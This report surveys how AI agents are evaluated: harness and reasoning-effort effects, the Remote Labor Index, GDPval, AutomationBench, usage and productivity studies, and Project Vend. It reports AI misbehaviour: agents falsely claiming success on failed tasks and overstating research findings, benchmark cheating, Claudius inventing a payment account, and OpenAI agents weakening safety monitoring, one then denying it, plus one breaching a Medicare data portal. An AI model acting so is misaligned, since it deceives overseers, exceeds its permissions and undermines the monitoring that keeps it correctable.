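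Liu and Han tested the effect of the harness more carefully by also rerunning the same harness with nothing changed. They ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on software repairs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and the median was also 13% when they reran the same harness. No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

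Some combinations of harness and model differed more. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Some of the difference in scores between harnesses may therefore come from how completely each one is connected to the benchmark.

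The test closest to office work used 400 spreadsheet tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 87.0% and 88.8% in all six runs across the three harnesses, and the lowest and highest scores came from the same harness.

The harness may matter more when an agent works from images than in these text-based cases, because it sets the size and number of screenshots the agent sees. Zhou and colleagues varied both for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on OSWorld tasks. The model scored 14.9% with one small screenshot at a time, 22.6% with one larger screenshot and 25.0% with the last four small ones. After training on successful attempts by GPT-5.5, it still gained about 8 points from a larger screenshot but only about 3 from seeing four. Opus 5's ten-point gain from openJiuwen's harness suggests that stronger models may also depend on such choices.

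Reasoning effort can make an even bigger difference. Zhou and colleagues kept the harness the same and changed only the effort setting. OSWorld 2.1 is a later release of *OSWORLD 2.0*.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Medium | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OSWorld | 48.1% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld | 60.3% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.5, OSWorld 2.1 | 5.8% | 38.6% | 33.2% |
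| GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.1 | 17.0% | 43.9% | 54.0% |

Some reasoning clearly helps, but more than medium effort helps less consistently. Most of these scores come from one run, so GPT-5.5's drop on the long tasks could be due to chance.

A higher step limit helps only if agents are running out of steps, which GPT-5.5 rarely did on *OSWORLD 2.0*. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so a higher limit may mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway.

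Reporting only the best of several attempts can hide differences between harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models in several harnesses on long AI research tasks, three times each. When the researchers counted only the best attempt, changing the harness moved no model's score by more than 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they averaged all three, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. The average is more useful to someone who can make only one attempt.

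### What to report, and who has checked

Careful testers would report the exact model, reasoning setting, harness and benchmark release, along with the limits on steps and time. They would list the tools and websites the agent could use and the tasks they left out. They would also explain how they treated cheating, because that choice alone moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270. They would report how often the grader wrongly passes an attempt and how often it wrongly fails one, and publish the trajectories with their screenshots so that other people could check these figures.

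Reruns are just as important. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, but the score comes from a single run, which can't show variation.

There are also fewer independent checks than leaderboards. Epoch AI's chart of *OSWORLD 2.0* results, for example, takes its figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Zhou and colleagues did run the models themselves. They don't claim to have reproduced the companies' scores, because most published scores come without a script that anyone can run, but the two sets of scores can be roughly compared. The figures for long tasks are from *OSWORLD 2.0* and its later release, and appear to be partial scores.

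| Test and model | Company's figure | Zhou and colleagues, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| Long tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 63.0% |
| Long tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 63.1% |
| Long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 43.9% |

The independent scores are close to the companies' figures for finding controls on a screen and fairly close for short tasks, but they are 7 to 22 points lower on long tasks. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, and the tests covered different subsets of tasks, so the gap doesn't mean the companies exaggerated. Raising Sol's effort to extra high closes almost half of its gap. But a user who runs one of these models at its medium setting in a basic harness should expect results closer to the right-hand column.

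## Agents on paid work and in everyday use

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) judges agents' work as a client would judge a floor plan, by looking at the whole thing and deciding whether to accept it. Most benchmark graders instead check a file or a database against a list. Professionals, most of them freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, had already completed the 240 projects used in the test.

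### The Remote Labor Index

Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for results.

Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate because a design could satisfy one and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

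Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the early work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on work of middling quality would be a better test, and matters more now that agents pass more often.

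At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. Others had corrupt files or inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

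The first five scores below come from Scale Labs and the last four from a product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

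Part of the early rise came from a more generous set-up. The first agents could spend $30 on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend $50, and Fable 5 could spend $150 because its tokens cost more. All three had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out.

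If Fable 5 had used its whole allowance every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. The actual cost was lower because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. But someone would have had to review six or seven deliverables to find an acceptable one.

### Fable 5.2's gain

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 99 of the 240 projects (41.3%), compared with 43 for Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz thinks this shows that the model can do work that no AI could do before. That's probably right, but the totals don't show which projects each model completed, and several weaker models together may have completed more than any one of them did alone.

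Anthropic's table doesn't show who judged the work, which could greatly affect the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models' work. It was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, but a judge could see this only by opening the model.

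If a judge had inflated Fable 5.2's score as much as Opus 4.8's, the true figure would be about 18%. That much inflation seems unlikely, because Fable 5.1 scores 17.9% in the same table, only slightly above the 15.8% that human evaluators gave Fable 5. Anthropic's figures therefore appear to follow a similar standard to the human evaluations. A score for Fable 5.2 on the index's own leaderboard would show whether its figure is inflated.

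Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, probably because it is better at producing what clients order. Its partial score on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1 was only slightly higher (89.3% against 87.2%), so better control of software explains little of the gain. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware and animation, which are common in the index and which earlier agents could not do. In the July examples, Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional piece.

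The time a project takes a professional is also a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed. For the three models tested in July, success stayed flat or rose slightly as the professionals' hours increased, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons. A musician can quickly transcribe some tunes that an agent can't, while an agent can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Human time is a better guide to difficulty when all the tasks need similar skills, as METR's programming tasks do.

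### GDPval and AutomationBench

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, tests agents on single deliverables such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same field compare an agent's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports an early result in which Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the person's work 47% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%.

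Both tests accept work that is as good as the professional's, so the pass mark can't explain such a gap. The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce well, whereas the index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio. By Mazeika and colleagues' comparison, the index's projects also take people more than twice as long as those in earlier benchmarks. They often require several files that have to match.

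Another explanation, from Windfall Trust, is that GDPval gives detailed instructions while the index uses real clients' vaguer ones. This is probably part of the reason, but the index's designers checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, treat both tests as well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that even very high scores would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession. For example, architects also have to find out what the client wants and deal with objections, which neither test covers.

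A third benchmark, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), tests routine office processes. It draws on patterns of work at Zapier, a company whose software connects business programs. One sales task asks the agent to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three deals with similar names. A spreadsheet lists old and new values for both the exchange rate and the customer's classification. The rule about whom to notify is somewhere in the inbox, and an urgent support case is filed under the customer's parent company.

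The agent has to change the right record and convert €120,000 to $156,000 at the newer rate. It must email the correct details to the executive and support teams and send nothing to three other teams. A program then runs six checks on the records and emails, and the agent passes only if all six succeed. The agent cannot ask questions. It works through direct connections to the programs, without a screen, so the benchmark tests office work but not clicking.

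In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. Fable 5.1's score of 31.4% is harder to interpret because a safety filter refused some steps and Claude Opus 5 stepped in on about 40% of the tasks, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Results also vary by department. The best score for any model is 68% in marketing and operations but 43% in human resources.

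Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, scores the same 657 tasks by the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking any rules. Claude Fable 5 led its *AutomationBench-AA* in July with 48.6%, and Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 79.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of the objectives, but its score falls to 77.8% once rule violations are counted, and to 53.9% on Zapier's test, where one failed check fails the whole task. The two tests may have used different reasoning settings, but much of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in finishing every part of a task without doing anything extra, such as emailing the wrong team.

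False reports of success were even more common here than on tau2-bench. In Zapier's analysis of some older models, a Claude Opus model reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%.

### Open-ended research

A freelance brief describes what the client wants, but part of a researcher's job is to work out which ideas are worth trying and whether a result means anything.

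In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether agents can invent such methods.

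In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This is a useful test because those researchers knew the problems well and the agents couldn't look up the answers. However, the researchers knew, or could probably guess, that an agent had done the work, and two questions are too few to give a success rate.

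The pattern fits METR's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks a program can check. In both studies the agents could write code and run experiments for a long time, so they were probably weaker at choosing ideas and interpreting results. However, the studies covered only one training method and two questions, which is a very small part of science.

### How people use agents

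Benchmarks usually leave an agent to work alone until it stops. Actual users can watch it, interrupt it and correct it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked between messages from the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was fairly steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users giving agents harder work or trusting them more.

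New users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. This may be because someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it to stop a mistake, while someone who approves every action can refuse permission. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

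These figures measure how much freedom people give an agent, and a long run may still end in a wrong result. They also predate the latest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a 30-hour run in which the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic chose this example from testing, so it doesn't show how long customers usually leave the model alone.

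Agents now account for a large part of AI use by volume. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) found that agents used 1.1 quadrillion of about two quadrillion tokens in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. Their share of requests from people would be much lower, because an agent may process millions of tokens to carry out one request. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers may not be typical.

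The same study looked for effects on hiring. It estimated each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with agents' weekly token use, then compared these estimates with data from 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

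This is indirect evidence about what agents can do. A company might advertise fewer jobs because agents are doing the work, because its managers expect them to do it soon, or because its industry is shrinking for another reason. The study found a larger difference, 4.73%, in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, which makes it more plausible that agents had an effect. But even a real fall in hiring wouldn't show that the agents were doing the work well.

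OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients' demand for freelance work was shifting rather than simply disappearing, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Some freelancers may therefore be doing larger jobs with AI. The Remote Labor Index can't measure this because its agents work without a person.

### Does AI save working time?

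Users' impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it.

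The developers used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They also had less to gain from these tools than most, since they already knew the code and had high standards for it. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time.

METR tried to update the result with a larger trial that began in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new ones, though the range of uncertainty for each group included a small slowdown. More importantly, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without it.

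If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR thought AI was probably saving more time than in early 2025, but considered the new estimates too unreliable to say how much, and decided to change the design. Other trials will probably have the same problem, because fewer people are willing to give up a tool for a random half of their work as it becomes more useful.

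Estimates for AI companies are now much higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This is compatible with the trial results, because it measures something different and Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using agents. It would be a mistake to expect an ordinary office to get the same benefit.

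### Project Vend

In Project Vend, an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for weeks at a time. Anthropic set up the project in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first. It chose what to stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while people restocked the shelves.

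Claudius could find suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It once announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and responded with alarm when staff pointed out that it was an AI.

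None of this required difficult computer skills. A shopkeeper has to remember a few rules and apply them even when a friendly customer asks for an exception. But Claudius often agreed to stop giving discounts, then started again within days. Such lapses are easy to miss in a benchmark of separate short tasks.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius gained better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

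Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but it was a weak supervisor, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped more. This fits the evidence on reviewers in long tasks. A supervisor built on the same kind of model may have the same tendency to please, whereas a rule that the agent must find an item's cost before quoting a price applies in every conversation.

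The agents were still easily led into mistakes. One was ready to agree to a contract fixing a future price for onions until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The new model, new tools and stricter procedures all came in the same phase, so it is unclear how much each improved the results. Customers who worked for Anthropic were also more interested in testing the shopkeeper than ordinary customers would be.

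### Published incidents

Companies also learn from their agents' accidents. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, ABC News reported, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might have been harmless persistence with a task, but had no satisfying explanation.

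In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. According to Information Age, the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

Such cases prove that serious failures can happen outside a test, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks that went well. Nineteen cases in a million tasks would be about one in 53,000, and nineteen in a billion would be about one in 53 million. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and those that OpenAI chose not to publish. A company that monitors its agents closely may therefore report more cases than a careless one with worse agents. The cluster in May and June could reflect a worse model, heavier use or a more thorough search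 of the records.

A case report can lead to a measurement. OpenAI based a new evaluation for GPT-6 Astra on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Running many agents through a similar situation shows how often they fail in it, but the failure rate in everyday use also depends on how often agents encounter that situation.
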